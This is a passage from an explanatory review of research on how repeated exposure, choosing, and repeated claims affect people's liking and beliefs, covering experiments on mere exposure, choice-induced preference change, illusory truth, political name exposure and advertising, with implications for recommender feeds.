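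In the second experiment, 105 people had to press a key whenever a particular item appeared. They liked that item much more than the rest (0.69 against 0.04), perhaps because searching for it made it stand out or because finding it was satisfying. Repetition alone did not significantly increase liking this time. The extra task may have distracted people from how often the other items appeared, or the result may have been due to chance.

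In the third experiment, some of the 400 participants watched mixed slideshows, in which items appeared nine times, three times, once or never. The others watched slideshows of two items that both appeared once, three times or nine times, depending on the participant.

| Slideshow | Liking after 1 showing | After 3 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items differ in frequency | −0.04 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Items appear equally often | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

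Repetition increased liking by 0.52 points when items competed and by 0.22 when they did not. People rated an item shown once, beside another also shown once, higher than an item shown three times in a mixed slideshow. Wariness of new things cannot easily explain this result, because three harmless exposures should reassure people more than one.

The fourth experiment was the most direct test. All 192 participants saw two items nine times each. For half the participants, these were the most frequent items, and the other items appeared three times or once. For the other half, they were the least frequent, and the other items appeared 18 or 27 times. Higher relative exposure increased liking, from 0.05 for the least frequent items in a slideshow to 0.19 for the middle ones and 0.22 for the most frequent. After accounting for relative exposure, Mrkva and Van Boven found no significant effect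 of the absolute number of exposures.

The difference of 0.17 points is only about a tenth of an SD. The design also has a weakness, because one group watched 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26 slides per set and the other watched 2 × (9 + 18 + 27) = 108. If the longer slideshow bored people, the boredom would have lowered their ratings and could have hidden a benefit of absolute exposure. Mrkva and Van Boven say that the effect of absolute exposure may not be zero, and their third experiment found a small one.

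In their fifth experiment, Mrkva and Van Boven changed only the items' appearance, not how often they were shown. They showed 180 people nine words or characters together, one of them in a different shade of grey. People liked that item more than the rest (0.51 against 0.15). Mrkva and Van Boven separately varied how easy the items were to read against the background, and ease increased liking by about the same amount. Salience and ease can therefore both increase liking, and repetition may work through either. Neither explains Chow's result, though, because his participants saw some faces more often than others, which should have made those faces both more salient and easier to process.

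### What a feed can do with relative exposure

A recommender system controls what share of a person's feed each kind of content gets. Suppose someone watches 60 clips in an evening, 20 each about cooking, football and news. If she stays twice as long and sees 40 of each, absolute exposure doubles but relative exposure stays the same. If the system instead shows her 60 clips, 40 about cooking and 10 each about football and news, she sees cooking four times as often as either alternative.

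If only relative exposure mattered, a platform could not make users like all its content more by showing them more of it. It could increase their liking for cooking content only at the expense of football or news. The third experiment suggests that increasing exposure to everything does raise liking a little, but less than half as much as increasing exposure to one thing above the rest. Similarly, if all creators or advertisers double their output, most of the advantage each hoped to gain disappears.

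A system may also be limited in how far it can usefully tilt a feed toward one topic. Mrkva and Van Boven note that a single new item among many familiar ones attracts attention because it is different. In a feed that is almost all cooking, the occasional football clip might stand out.

Applying these findings to feeds assumes that repeated exposure works the same way there as in the experiments. Participants saw the competing items within minutes of one another, and nobody has established whether people compare frequencies in the same way across weeks of scrolling, or whether what they see elsewhere counts too. Mrkva and Van Boven also expect weaker effects for people with strong preferences or expertise, and in settings where items differ so much in quality that frequency hardly matters. Most people's feeds probably meet at least one of these conditions.

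### Repeating things people dislike

The fourth experiment also tested whether repetition increases liking for disliked things. Half the participants saw words with positive meanings, such as "triumph" and "sunrise", and half saw negative ones, such as "vomit" and "bankrupt". They also saw Turkish and Chinese words that the experimenters described as positive or negative. Liking for the positive words rose from 0.67 at the lowest relative exposure to 0.96 at the highest. Liking for the negative words stayed about the same, at −0.60 and −0.57.

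Mrkva and Van Boven think two effects cancelled out: repetition made people like the negative words more, but it also made their evaluations more extreme, which for a word like "vomit" means more negative. The evidence for this is incomplete. Participants said they felt more strongly about the frequent words, but their liking ratings did not move significantly further from neutral. In the fifth experiment, making a negative word stand out raised its rating slightly but not significantly, so there was no sign of deeper dislike.

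The best-known case of repetition deepening dislike is a set of 2013 experiments described by Smith. Aaron Meskin and colleagues repeatedly showed people paintings by Thomas Kinkade, whom several of the researchers considered a bad painter. People liked the paintings less after seeing them more often. They may simply have noticed more of the paintings' flaws, which would be learning rather than an effect of repetition itself. People have much less to learn in this way from repeatedly seeing a single unpleasant word.

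Feeds sometimes show people content they dislike because it gets a reaction from them. Judging from these experiments, repetition alone probably won't make them like that content. It probably won't make them dislike it much more either, unless each new post also gives them another reason to.

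## Whether choosing something makes people like it more

People using a feed pick some videos and skip others. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that picking something makes a person like it more. If they are right, a recommender system could change people's tastes through the choices it offers as well as through what it repeats.

The classic experiment is in Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). Brehm showed each participant eight new products worth about $15 to $30 each, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio. Participants rated how desirable each one was, chose between two of them, and then gave ratings again. They tended to rate the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists call this design the free-choice paradigm, and they call the growing gap the spreading of alternatives:

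spread = (change in rating of chosen item) − (change in rating of rejected item)

If the toaster goes from 5 to 6 after someone chooses it, and the lamp goes from 5 to 4.5, the spread is 1.5.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, became the standard explanation for why people rate something higher after choosing it. Someone who picks a toaster over a lamp has to live with whatever she disliked about the toaster and give up whatever she liked about the lamp. Festinger thought this conflict is uncomfortable and that people relieve it by raising their opinion of what they chose and lowering their opinion of what they rejected. The discomfort should be greatest when the two options are about equally attractive, so hard choices should change ratings more than easy ones.

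Daryl Bem proposed that people work out what they like partly by observing their own behaviour. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo but forgets that it was on promotion, and concludes that she must like it. Bem's explanation doesn't require discomfort or a hard choice, so it could apply more easily to the casual choices people make in a feed.

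### How a fixed preference can look like a changed one

For about fifty years, psychologists treated the spread, the widening gap between people's ratings of the options they chose and rejected, as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In 2010, Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* showed that the spread can appear even when preferences stay the same.

Suppose that on a ten-point scale the toaster is truly worth 6 to someone and the lamp 4. Ratings are never perfectly accurate, and the first time she happens to rate both at 5. The experimenter therefore treats them as equally attractive and asks her to choose. She picks the toaster, because she does prefer it. The next time she rates them, the errors have gone and she gives them 6 and 4:

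spread = (6 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 2

Her choice didn't change anything. It only told the experimenter which of the two ratings was more likely to rise.

People also sometimes choose carelessly. If she picked the lamp, the same ratings would give a spread of −2. If she picks the toaster 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and if she chooses by tossing a coin, the average is zero. The artefact therefore depends on two ordinary facts, that ratings contain errors and that people's choices reflect their preferences at least a little.

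Some experimenters included a control group that rated the products twice without choosing, but this didn't solve the problem. Chen and Risen explain that about a quarter of participants choose the item they initially rated lower, and that experimenters often dropped these people from the analysis. The control group contained similar people, but experimenters couldn't identify and drop them because they never made a choice. The remaining choosers were therefore people whose ratings of the two items were more likely to move apart even if choosing had no effect.

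Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times, with ten imaginary participants and 80 items each time. The participants' preferences never changed, but their ratings and choices contained random errors. When two items had equal first ratings, their ratings still moved apart after a participant chose between them. When the first ratings were more than two points apart, they hardly moved further apart, because they had already shown which item the participant preferred. Dissonance theory also predicts that ratings will move apart more after hard choices than easy ones, so finding this pattern in an experiment doesn't show that dissonance caused it.

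The artefact also casts doubt on well-known evidence that choices can change preferences even when people don't remember making them. After people with amnesia chose between options, the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected ones widened. Izuma and Murayama point out that rating errors can produce this spread without any memory of the choice.

### When the artefact runs the other way

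Chen and Risen also presented a proof that fixed preferences always produce a positive spread on average. In 2015, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof was wrong. Chen and Risen had assumed that a gap between two items' first ratings would be just as large, on average, in the second ratings. But when someone rates two items far apart, part of the gap is often due to chance, so the second gap tends to be smaller.

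For example, suppose that the toaster is worth 6 and the lamp 5, but the first ratings are 7 and 5. The person chooses the toaster and then rates both accurately:

spread = (6 − 7) − (5 − 5) = −1

This time the artefact makes it look as though choosing the toaster made her like it less. In one of Alós-Ferrer and Shi's simulations, with ratings from 1 to 19, the average spread was positive for items with equal first ratings but negative for items rated two points apart. They also proved that, under assumptions most experiments probably meet, the artefact is always positive on average when the first ratings are equal.

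Alós-Ferrer and Shi still consider the design unsound, because a valid test should find no change in people whose preferences are fixed. But they think the older experiments, taken together, remain informative. If the artefact were the only cause, researchers should often have found negative spreads, unless those results went unpublished. This defence is limited, because experimenters who wanted to create dissonance usually paired items with similar ratings, for which the artefact tends to be positive.

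### Repairing the experiment

Chen and Risen solved this by adding a group that rates everything twice before choosing. A choice can't affect ratings that people have already given, so any spread in this group must come from the artefact. Researchers can isolate the effect of choosing by subtracting this spread from the spread in the group that chose after the first rating but before the second.

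In their first experiment of this kind, Chen and Risen detected no effect after subtracting the artefact. In the second, they made the choice more important to participants, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Subtraction works only if both groups choose equally carefully. People who choose at the end of a session may be tired and choose less carefully. Careless choices produce a smaller artefact, so the researchers would subtract too little and overestimate the effect.

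Another solution is to make sure that the choice cannot reflect what people prefer. Izuma and Murayama describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and others in which participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second, but the screen showed only meaningless strings of letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice. This method removes the artefact completely, but participants never really weigh one option against another, and it works only if they believe the cover story.

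Alós-Ferrer and others tried to keep real choices in the experiment. They took two items that a participant had rated equally and paired one with a better item and the other with a worse one, so that the participant would probably reject the first and choose the second. Izuma and Murayama objected that excluding cases in which participants chose unexpectedly allowed hidden preferences to influence the result again. A further analysis of all the cases still found an effect, but couldn't show its size because it counted some rejected items as chosen.

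### How large the effect is

Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from experiments that controlled for the artefact and found an effect size of d = 0.26, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier analysis of 18 studies that used the traditional design found an effect size of 0.61.

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) draws on much more data, pooling 43 studies with 2,191 participants. All the studies used versions of the free-choice paradigm designed to avoid the artefact. The pooled effect was d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and there was no evidence of publication bias. This is the best estimate so far, and it suggests that choosing something does change how people rate it, by about two thirds as much as the older studies implied.

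But the estimate may still be somewhat too high. The studies averaged only about 51 participants each. Many checks for publication bias compare small studies with large ones, so they can miss the bias when few studies are large. The estimate also depends on how well each study removed the artefact, and Izuma and Murayama thought some early attempts had only partly succeeded.

In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) asked 178 people online to rate 100 snacks from 1 to 100, choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and rate the snacks again. The average spread was about 2 points. The experiment had no group that rated the snacks twice before choosing, but Lee and Holyoak compared the results with simulations and concluded that the artefact alone could not explain them.

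Two of Lee and Holyoak's three groups also rated both snacks at the moment of choice. By then the ratings had already moved apart by 4.0 points in one group and 6.5 in the other. Much of the change therefore seems to happen while people are deciding, whereas Festinger thought it came afterwards. By the final ratings, the change had shrunk to about 2 points. The 6.5 figure may be inflated, because that group could indicate a choice only by moving one rating above the other.

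### Choices with money at stake

Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether the effect extends to choices with real consequences. One of their target lotteries paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first chose between the target and a worse lottery, such as one with the top prize cut to £4.50. Others chose between the target and a better one. Almost everyone takes the better lottery, so the researchers could decide at random who would choose the target and who would reject it, without deceiving anybody.

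Everyone then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Each participant completed this procedure for eight targets, and one of their 16 choices, picked at random, determined their pay. The main analysis covered the 586 people who had always taken the better lottery in the first stage. On average, those who had chosen the targets earlier chose them again 6.05 times out of eight, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. The researchers found no effect for the four most difficult pairs either.

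Another group had never seen the target lotteries before the second stage and chose them 6.06 times on average. Seeing a lottery once beforehand therefore made no detectable difference, although a single viewing is a weak test of the mere-exposure effect.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic preregistered the experiment and designed it to detect an effect as small as d = 0.2, so they would probably have detected one of 0.40. But lotteries leave less room for changes of taste than snacks or holidays, because participants can see every prize and probability. The first choices were also deliberately obvious, so participants gave up nothing of value and had no dissonance to resolve. They also learned little about themselves from preferring £4.70 to £4.50. The result suggests that choosing has little effect when the alternative is plainly worse, but hard choices could still change preferences.

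### How long the effect lasts

Most experiments collect the second ratings within minutes. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) reports the longest follow-up. Students rated 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6, made hypothetical choices between pairs of them, and rated them again. In a control group, a computer made the choices. Participants rated the destinations once more two and a half to three years later.

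After hard choices, students rated their chosen destinations more highly, both on the day and about three years later. Their ratings of rejected destinations did not fall significantly. In the control group, where a computer made the choices, the choices had no effect on ratings at either time.

Only 18 people completed the follow-up, nine from each group. The control group made its own choices at the end of the study, to show how much spread the artefact alone would produce. Izuma and Murayama doubt that choices made three years later contain the same amount of error as those made on the first day, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. They also note that Sharot and colleagues did not report a significant difference between the groups' long-term spreads after this correction. Sharot and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have partly remembered the ratings they gave just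 after choosing.

Other evidence suggests the effect fades much sooner. Lee and Holyoak cite studies in which it diminished over about ten days, or within 15 minutes when participants did other tasks in the meantime. In their own study, about half to two thirds of the initial spread disappeared by the end of the session. How long the effect normally lasts remains unclear, and one follow-up of 18 people is not enough to show that a single choice usually changes preferences for years.

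The students in Sharot's experiment also never had to find out whether they would enjoy the places they chose. Sharot and colleagues describe a 1971 study of business school graduates' attitudes to jobs, in which experience of the chosen option reduced the graduates' extra liking for it, but their lower opinion of the rejected option persisted. The study predates the corrections for the artefact, so its results need some caution. Still, it makes sense that experience would matter more than having chosen. Someone who picks a video usually finds out within seconds whether it is good, but she may never watch the one she rejected.

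Even infants seem to like things less after not choosing them. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 infants, who later avoided options they had not chosen. The researchers designed the experiments to rule out attraction to novelty and existing preferences as explanations. Infants have little self-image to protect, so these results suggest that the effect doesn't depend on adults' need to justify their decisions.

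### The failed replication of a related experiment

Psychologists have also tested dissonance theory by persuading people to argue for something they oppose, a method known as induced compliance. They might ask students to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, telling some that they can refuse and simply instructing the others to write it. According to the theory, students who feel free to refuse can't blame anyone else for what they wrote, so they should feel more discomfort and move their attitudes further towards the essay's position.

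Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 recruits at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each condition and found a very large effect (d = 2.40). In the new version, people who were reminded that they could refuse did feel freer to do so, rating their freedom at 6.50 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those who received instructions. But the two groups' attitudes afterwards did not differ significantly.

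Earlier researchers had often excluded participants who didn't write the essay as instructed, sometimes about a fifth of the group. These participants are likely to have the strongest opinions and be the hardest to persuade, so excluding them can create an apparent effect, much as excluding people who made inconvenient choices did in the free-choice paradigm. Vaidis and colleagues included these participants in their main analysis and reached the same conclusion when they left them out.

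The result counts against dissonance theory, because the feeling of having chosen freely is supposed to drive the change. It doesn't directly contradict Enisman and colleagues' estimate. Their studies asked people to choose between two things they might like, and people's ratings can change for reasons other than discomfort, such as weighing the options more carefully or inferring a taste from what they picked, so the effect could be real even if dissonance, its best-known explanation, is wrong.

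Vaidis and colleagues did find that people who wrote an essay arguing against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about a neutral topic. Thinking of arguments may persuade people whether or not they feel free to refuse the task. That could matter for people who write social media posts, but it has little to do with picking one video over another.

### Choices in a feed

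None of these experiments used a feed, and several differences suggest that the effect would usually be weaker in one. In the experiments, people see two options side by side and pick one. On TikTok, the software picks the next video and plays it automatically. Similarly, a computer chose holidays for Sharot's control group, and its choices made no detectable difference to how much people liked the destinations. The control group was small, but the result fits both Festinger's and Bem's explanations, since people have little reason to justify a choice they didn't make or infer their preferences from it. People could still come to like an automatically played video more through mere exposure.

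Searching for a recipe, following a cook or tapping one of six thumbnails is closer to what Brehm's participants did. These choices are usually quick, but speed may not prevent the effect. In Lee and Holyoak's ordinary choice condition, participants took an average of 1.8 seconds to choose between two snacks, and their ratings still spread by about 2 points.

Skipping a video is harder to classify, because a viewer who swipes past a football clip doesn't know what will come next and so isn't choosing between two attractive options. She might still infer that she doesn't care much for football. If rejection lowers liking and the lower opinion persists, as the study of graduates suggests, skipping could gradually put her off things she might have enjoyed. This is only a possibility, because nobody in these experiments made repeated choices of that kind.

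A platform could also try to make someone like a particular video by showing it among weak alternatives, so that she picks it. The lottery experiment tested almost the same strategy, and people who had chosen a target over something worse were no more likely to choose it later. The strategy might work better with videos, because their quality is less obvious. Dissonance theory predicts a stronger effect when both options are good, but the platform then has less control over which one she chooses.

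Even if choosing something makes people like it more, the effect might be limited to that item. Experiments on choice measure liking for the same snack or holiday that people chose or rejected, whereas a feed would have to change liking for a whole category to alter someone's tastes much. Suppose a viewer chooses one pasta recipe over another, and her ratings go from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4. Her average liking for the two recipes is still 5. As the feed responds to her clicks by showing more cooking videos, she will more often be choosing between one cooking video and another. Those choices may change which recipes she prefers without making her keener on cooking. If ratings of chosen items rise more than ratings of rejected ones fall, as Sharot and colleagues found, her average could increase slightly.

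A heavy user may make hundreds of choices in a day, so a small effect from each could in principle build up, but the effects can't simply be added, since 100 shifts of 2 points would exceed a 100-point scale. In Lee and Holyoak's data, for each extra 10 points between the first ratings of two snacks, the spread was about 1.3 to 2.1 points smaller. Some of this pattern is probably the shrinking of chance gaps that Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe. If the rest is real, the effect limits itself, because once someone clearly prefers cooking to football, choosing between them is easy and does little to widen the gap.

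## Repeated claims, headlines and advertisements

Most posts, headlines and advertisements carry a message, unlike the shapes, melodies and nonsense words used in exposure experiments. Repeating a message can change what people believe as well as what they like. Someone who keeps hearing that seed oils are harmful may start cooking with butter without liking its taste any more than before.

### Repeated statements seem truer

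People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements that few of them could check from memory, such as obscure trivia. Later they rate the truth of a list that mixes some of those statements with new ones, and they usually rate the repeated statements as truer.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies had reported larger effects than large ones, a common sign of publication bias, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported statistically significant results. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a line relating each result to the square of its standard error (SE), a measure of imprecision that shrinks as studies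 get larger:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × SE²

b₀ estimates the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. For example, with invented numbers, if results with an SE of 0.3 average 0.64 and results with an SE of 0.1 average 0.40, then b₁ is 0.24 / (0.09 − 0.01) = 3, and b₀ is 0.40 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.37.

The real data also gave g = 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Most of the published results lacked at least one figure needed to calculate g, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how Ye and colleagues filled in the missing figures.

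Repetition increased belief in news headlines much less (0.17) than belief in trivia and similar statements (0.41). Researchers usually pick trivia that people can't judge, whereas readers have other reasons to believe or doubt many headlines. The lower figure is probably the better guide to news in a feed, though its interval runs from 0.01 to 0.34.

A claim apparently doesn't have to recur word for word for repetition to work, which matters because feeds seldom repeat the identical item. Reworded statements gained 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repetitions, although only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording and the difference was not reliable. Both leading explanations allow for this. The first is fluency, meaning that a familiar idea is easier to process, even in new words. The second is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so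 the statement seems more coherent the next time.

The effect of repetition depended heavily on what people did when they first saw the statements. It was 0.47 among those who merely read them, 0.42 among those who did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement was, and only 0.10 among those who judged whether each statement was true. This reduction seems to wear off after about two days. Someone scrolling for entertainment is probably closer to the first two groups.

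General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, whether they came before the first reading or before the final ratings. But when participants had some indication that a particular statement was false, repetition lowered its rating (−0.18). Corrections and unreliable sources reduced the effect of repetition most. Simple labels showed no reliable benefit, but this finding is based on only five results.

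The effect was 0.46 when people gave their ratings immediately, 0.36 when they gave them on a later day within a week, and 0.25 after more than a week. The studies also differed in other ways, and Ye and colleagues found no steady decline after adjusting for those differences. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026), a registered replication, cites earlier work that still detected the effect after a month.

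In nearly all these studies, each participant rated both repeated and new statements. Only five results came from studies in which one group judged repeated statements and another judged new ones. Their average effect was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether repetition had an effect. If the illusory truth effect depends on contrast, as Mrkva and Van Boven found for liking, a claim would gain less from repetition in a feed where the other claims were equally familiar. Each further repetition also tends to add less than the one before, according to research cited in *True and Moral by Repetition*.

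These results all concern belief, not liking. Moral disapproval is closer to an attitude, and repetition seems to weaken it. *Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2019) found that people thought it less unethical to publish and share a fake headline if they had seen it before, even when it was clearly labeled as false and they didn't believe it. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) reported that the same basic effect clearly reappeared in a new test of the idea. A feed might therefore make people more tolerant of false stories without convincing them of any, though tolerating a story more doesn't mean liking it or agreeing with it.

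### Votes for invented candidates

Pfister and colleagues tested whether a name can win votes simply by appearing often in the news. In four preregistered online experiments, participants clicked through 40 pages of a newspaper from an invented country, Rifaa. Their task was to follow the share prices of five companies at the bottom of each page, and they could earn a bonus by picking the best company. A headline on each page mentioned either Smith or Jones. One of the names, chosen at random for each participant, appeared in 95% of the headlines in the first three experiments and in all of them in the fourth. Participants then imagined that Rifaa was electing a leader and voted for Smith or Jones.

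| Headlines | Voters | Share voting for the frequent name |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to positive | 88 | 81.8% |
| Negative | 89 | 41.6% |
| Balanced | 144 | 63.2% |
| Balanced, other name never shown | 143 | 69.2% |

The first result is the most striking but the least suitable as a measure of exposure, because the frequent name also appeared beside more good news. The third experiment is a fairer test. Its 63.2% share for the frequent name means that about 26% of voters followed that name, if all the others chose at random (0.26 + 0.74/2 = 0.63). By the same calculation, 64% followed it in the first experiment.

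With negative headlines, the name that appeared more often got slightly fewer than half the votes, a result that chance could easily explain. Bad publicity therefore didn't help, but any harm it did was smaller than the benefit of good publicity.

Participants in the last two experiments also rated the candidate whose name appeared more often as more active and assertive. Those who saw a bigger difference in activity were somewhat more likely to vote for that candidate. Some of them may have inferred that a politician who is always in the news must be getting things done, which is fairly sensible for someone who knows nothing else about the candidate.

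### Repeated slant in search results and health news

In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) used real candidates. In May 2016 they recruited Americans who were undecided about how to vote in that year's presidential election and analysed data from 528 of them. Participants spent up to 15 minutes at a time looking up Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton on an imitation of Google. Some saw results that started with pages favouring Trump, others saw results that started with pages favouring Clinton, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate. Some people searched once and others three times, with the same slant each time.

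The researchers report the results as "vote manipulation power", which compares the number of people who favoured the promoted candidate before (p) and after (p′):

VMP = 100 × (p′ − p) / p

The share of participants favouring the candidate rose by 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. These increases are relative to the starting share, so if half of the participants favoured the candidate at the start, an increase of 22.6% would bring the share to 61.3%. On an 11-point scale of voting preference, people moved by 0.60 points, or about 0.2 SD, after three searches, and two thirds of that shift had happened by the end of the first search.

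The searches also did little to make people like the promoted candidate more. After three searches, participants' overall impression of that candidate had risen by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, while their impression of the opponent had fallen by 0.81. Each search offered some new pages as well as old ones, so participants may have come to dislike the opponent more because they learned new negative things, rather than because of repetition.

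Epstein and colleagues' second experiment used an imitation of Twitter and the 2019 Australian election, which its American participants knew almost nothing about. Two critical news alerts among 14 posts produced a VMP of 49.7%, which rose to 69.1% after two more rounds with new alerts. In a third experiment, with an imitation of Amazon's Alexa, VMP rose from 72.1% to 98.6%. The researchers preregistered none of the experiments. In every experiment, they asked people about their vote again straight after each exposure, which may have encouraged some to give the answer the material seemed to call for. In the search experiment, about a quarter of those who saw slanted results appeared to notice the bias.

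*Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* (Secară and Opre, 2026) describes a longer experiment in Romania. Participants, mostly students, read one full-length article a day for two weeks. Some read only articles in favour of dietary supplements, some only articles against them, and some a mixture, while a control group read about space exploration. Participants rated, on 100-point scales, how effective and how harmful supplements were and whether they would recommend them to a loved one. Their overall score was the sum of the three ratings, with the harm rating reversed.

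At the end, people who had read the negative articles scored 33 points lower than the control group, after adjustment for their other reading. Secară and Opre report this gap as d = 0.32, but dividing the 33 points by the standard deviation of the scores, about 54 points, gives roughly 0.6. People who had read the positive articles did not differ reliably from the control group. A reaction-time test of automatic associations with supplements showed no reliable change in any group.

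Nearly all of the change in the negative group came in the first week, when its average score fell from 202 to 151. The score fell only to 148 in the second week, although participants kept reading a new article every day. The three ratings also changed by very different amounts. Perceived harm rose by about 20 points in the negative group and stayed level in the control group. Willingness to recommend supplements fell by 15 points in the negative group, but also by 10 in the control group. The articles seem to have changed beliefs about the harm of supplements considerably, but willingness to recommend them only a little.

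Repetition may not have caused the change in opinions, because the 12 negative articles covered different risks and gave different arguments. Of the 345 people who started, 117 dropped out, and the platform removed anyone who missed a day, so the results describe fairly persistent readers. Secară and Opre took their final measurements at the end of the second week of articles, so the experiment can't show whether the new opinions lasted.

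### Why unknown candidates and single sessions give large effects

The effects in these experiments were largest when people judged someone they had never heard of, a few minutes after the exposure. Pfister and colleagues' participants knew nothing about Smith and Jones apart from the headlines, so even a slight preference could decide their vote.

Suppose repetition makes the average voter like Smith 0.1 points more than Jones. Voters' preferences between the two also vary for other reasons, but because voters know nothing about either candidate, the SD is only 0.3 points. If these preferences follow a bell curve, Smith gets Φ(0.1/0.3) = 63% of the vote, about the same as in the third experiment. In a real election, party, policies and past record might raise the SD to 1.5 points. Repetition would still add 0.1 points to Smith's lead in liking, but Smith would get only Φ(0.1/1.5) = 53% of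 the vote.

As with familiar words, that effect would probably be smaller for a politician whose name people already know well. *True and Moral by Repetition* makes a similar point about stereotypes. Someone who hears that an invented people, the Tikus, are friendly knows nothing else about them, but someone who hears that Germans are efficient has probably heard it before and may have met some Germans.

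Single sessions also make an effect easier to find, because participants hear no opposing campaign, talk to no friends and have little time to forget. Pfister and colleagues describe a field experiment in Japan without these advantages. People who followed a politician's posts on Twitter for a month came to feel more warmly towards the politician, but the researchers found no effect on how they voted.

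Pfister and colleagues accept that their results probably don't apply to committed partisans. They expect name exposure to matter more in contests for mayor, sheriff or school board, and in primaries, where voters often know little about any of the candidates. Recommender systems may have a similar effect on preferences for unfamiliar musicians, brands and writers, since people have no settled view of those either.

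### Pairing something with pleasant or unpleasant things

Besides repeating an advertisement, advertisers usually show the product next to something appealing, such as a beautiful kitchen or a happy family, in the hope that the good feeling will transfer to the product. Psychologists call this transfer evaluative conditioning. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) pooled 505 effect sizes from 23,845 participants in studies that used such pairings to change people's existing attitudes or behaviour. The average effect was g = 0.21. It was smaller when researchers measured it after a delay, and there was some evidence of publication bias, so the lasting effect may be lower still.

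That is less than half the 0.54 from Bornstein's pooled mere exposure experiments, even though pairing adds a pleasant or unpleasant association to the repetition. The most likely reason is that mere exposure experiments mostly use things people have never seen, whereas these interventions try to change opinions people already hold.

### When advertisements wear out

The meta-analysis *Advertising Repetition* (2015) found that attitudes in experiments were most favourable after about ten exposures to the same advertisement. Recall of the advertisement rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure. Advertisers call the later loss of effect wear-out, and it resembles the inverted U found in some laboratory experiments on mere exposure.

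The turning point may now come later. WARC, a marketing information service, describes a newer study by Jennifer Lee Burton and others in which people tolerated more than ten exposures. Earlier research had suggested an optimum between three and ten. Burton and her co-authors think the growth of media in people's lives explains part of the difference. Since people now see many more messages, ten showings of one advertisement may be a smaller share of what they see than before. That would fit the evidence on relative exposure, though the study did not set out to test it.

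A campaign might also delay wear-out by running different advertisements for the same brand, much as a feed shows different recipes on the same subject.

### What television advertising does to sales

A company gains little from people liking its advertisement unless they buy the product, and the effect of advertising on sales is hard to measure. Companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, so advertising and sales can rise together even if the advertising has no effect.

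Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, got round this by using partly haphazard variation in how much television advertising American cities receive each week. The variation arises because advertisers buy as much as 80% of airtime well in advance and stations sell some of the rest in cheap bundles. They compared sales in the same shops across weeks for 288 brands of groceries and similar goods, allowing for prices, seasons and national trends. As a check, they also compared neighbouring counties in different television markets.

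Their model lets advertising build up and fade. If aₜ is the amount of advertising in week t, its accumulated stock is

Aₜ = aₜ + δaₜ₋₁ + δ²aₜ₋₂ + …

going back 52 weeks, where δ is the fraction that carries over from one week to the next. With an invented δ of 0.9, an advertisement counts for half as much after about six and a half weeks and for about 6% as much after six months. A company that shows 100 advertisements every week builds up a stock of about 1,000, at which point each week's fading cancels out that week's new advertising. From then on, repetition only maintains the effect.

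Shapiro and colleagues measured the effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. The median was 0.014, counting both immediate and later sales. Doubling a typical brand's advertising would therefore raise its sales by about 1% (2^0.014 ≈ 1.01). For two thirds of the brands, the estimate was not distinguishable from zero.

Earlier reviews of published studies put the average elasticity above 0.15, which would mean 11% more sales from the same doubling. Publication bias probably explains much of the gap. In the 1980s, researchers randomly varied the advertisements that cable television showed to different households, and in 1995 Leonard Lodish and others reported the results for 141 brands. Established products had an average elasticity of 0.05. Lodish's results are much closer to the new estimate than to the earlier reviews, and according to Shapiro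 and colleagues, they were almost certainly not selected for being positive or statistically significant.

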